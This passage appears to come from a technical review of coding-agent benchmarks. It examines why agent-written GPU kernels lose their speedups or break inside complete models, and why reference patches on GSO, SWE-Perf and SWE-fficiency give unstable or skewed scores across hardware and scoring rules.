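The agents could avoid most of these failures if they could test for them. When the researchers froze each agent's smaller winners and had it rewrite the larger components on top of them, the number of correct winning layers and blocks rose from 45 to 80. This is close to the earlier check in which an agent tries again with the held-out case visible. The increase suggests that the original failures came largely from testing each part alone, though the agents also had a second attempt at every component.

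### Results inside complete models

The researchers then installed each agent's winning kernels in 11 complete models and ran real requests. Each agent had two sets of winners, one written separately and one written on top of frozen parts, which made 110 installations in total. Only 22 ran correctly without changes. Some kernels could not pass through PyTorch's compiler, some crashed on shapes that the separate tests had never produced, and some assumed a fixed batch size. A few sets ran without errors but ruined the results, including one that made an image generator produce only textures.

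Judging correctness is harder for a whole model, because one rounding difference can change a word and then everything after it. *FastKernels* therefore runs the production version twice and measures how much the two runs differ. For language models, it compares the predicted next word after the same preceding text. An agent's version gets full marks if it differs from the production version no more than production runs usually differ from each other.

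After the researchers removed the kernels that broke each model, average speedups ranged from 0.96 to 1.25, compared with up to 6.6 for components timed alone. The agents' rankings also changed. Claude Code matched or beat KDA at every level when components ran separately. But KDA's kernels worked in all 11 complete models and Claude Code's in only six, and KDA's overall score was three times as high. Their speedups were similar, at 1.13 and 1.09. The overall score multiplies speed, correctness and coverage, so KDA's lead mostly reflects failures that a careful engineer might repair.

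Production software also improves, which can erase a speedup even if the agent's code stays the same. Over 127 days in 2026, new releases of the serving program vLLM raised the median model's throughput on NVIDIA's B200 by 7%. For one model, gpt-oss-120b, throughput rose 2.8-fold on the B200 but only 4% on the older H200. Reports of agents' speedups should therefore include the date and software version as well as the machine.

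### Reference speedups that fail on replay

Benchmarks for whole codebases usually compare an agent's change with a human expert's, called the reference patch. *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?* (July 2026) checked whether reference patches keep their speedups. The researchers ran 740 of them three times on each of four types of Google Cloud machine, with Intel and AMD processors released between 2019 and 2025. They applied each benchmark's own rule for accepting a task.

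| Benchmark | Tasks | Faster than the original code in all 12 replays | Met the benchmark's rule in all 12 | Median change in running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSO | 102 | 91 | 39 | −54% |
| SWE-Perf | 140 | 48 | 11 | −0.03% |
| SWE-fficiency | 498 | 470 | 411 | −56% |

Budanaz and colleagues cite the 39 and the 11 as tasks where the patches keep their signal, but the two low figures have different causes. On GSO, most patches stayed faster than the original code everywhere. However, the rule normally requires a speedup of at least 1.2 on every selected test, and 52 patches that always beat the original code missed that mark at least once or failed another part of the rule. Requiring success in all 12 replays is also strict, since a patch with a 95% chance of passing each replay would pass all 12 only 54% of the time.

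SWE-Perf has a more basic problem: the typical gain was almost zero (−0.03%), although running times varied less between replays than in the other two benchmarks. That figure counts only gains that pass a statistical test, so the raw change may be larger. Even so, many of these patches would probably fail on repeated runs on a single machine, so they are weak evidence about the effect of hardware. One likely cause of the small gains is that SWE-Perf times ordinary unit tests, which may hardly use the code that the expert improved.

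Scores on these benchmarks are less certain as a result. GSO counts an agent as successful if its patch is at least as fast as the reference. If the reference's speedup falls from 1.3 to 1.1 on a new machine while the agent's stays at 1.2, a failure becomes a success even though the agent's patch is the same. On most SWE-Perf tasks, a small difference between an agent and the reference could be noise. Keeping only GSO's 39 stable tasks would remove much of this uncertainty but increase sampling error. An agent that solved 40% of them would have a margin of error of about 15 percentage points, compared with about 10 on the full set.

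SWE-fficiency has the most stable references, but its scoring rule makes a few tasks decisive. For each task, it divides the agent's speedup by the reference's to get a ratio SR, then combines the N tasks with a harmonic mean:

$$\text{score} = \frac{N}{\sum_{i=1}^{N} 1/\max(\text{SR}_i,\ 0.001)}$$

A task adds 1 to the sum when the agent matches the reference and 1,000 when the agent's ratio is the lowest permitted. Across eight public submissions, the ten worst of the 498 tasks accounted for between 58.5% and 82.8% of the weight. The submission using GPT-5 ranked second on SWE-fficiency but seventh of the eight on GSO. *PerfAgent* also uses the ratio SR to compare its agent with human experts.

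*SWE-Opt* (2026) offers a partial remedy. It accepts a speedup only if it exceeds a threshold based on how much running times vary within and between containers, the isolated environments in which it runs the code. This should exclude tasks like most of those in SWE-Perf. The threshold would account for differences between processors only if the containers ran on different machines.

The audit replayed only human patches, so it doesn't show how often agents' changes lose their speed on new hardware. One of GSO's human patches failed because it relied on a processor instruction that did not work on every machine. Budanaz and colleagues skipped 29% of their agents' C programs because of the same kind of dependence.
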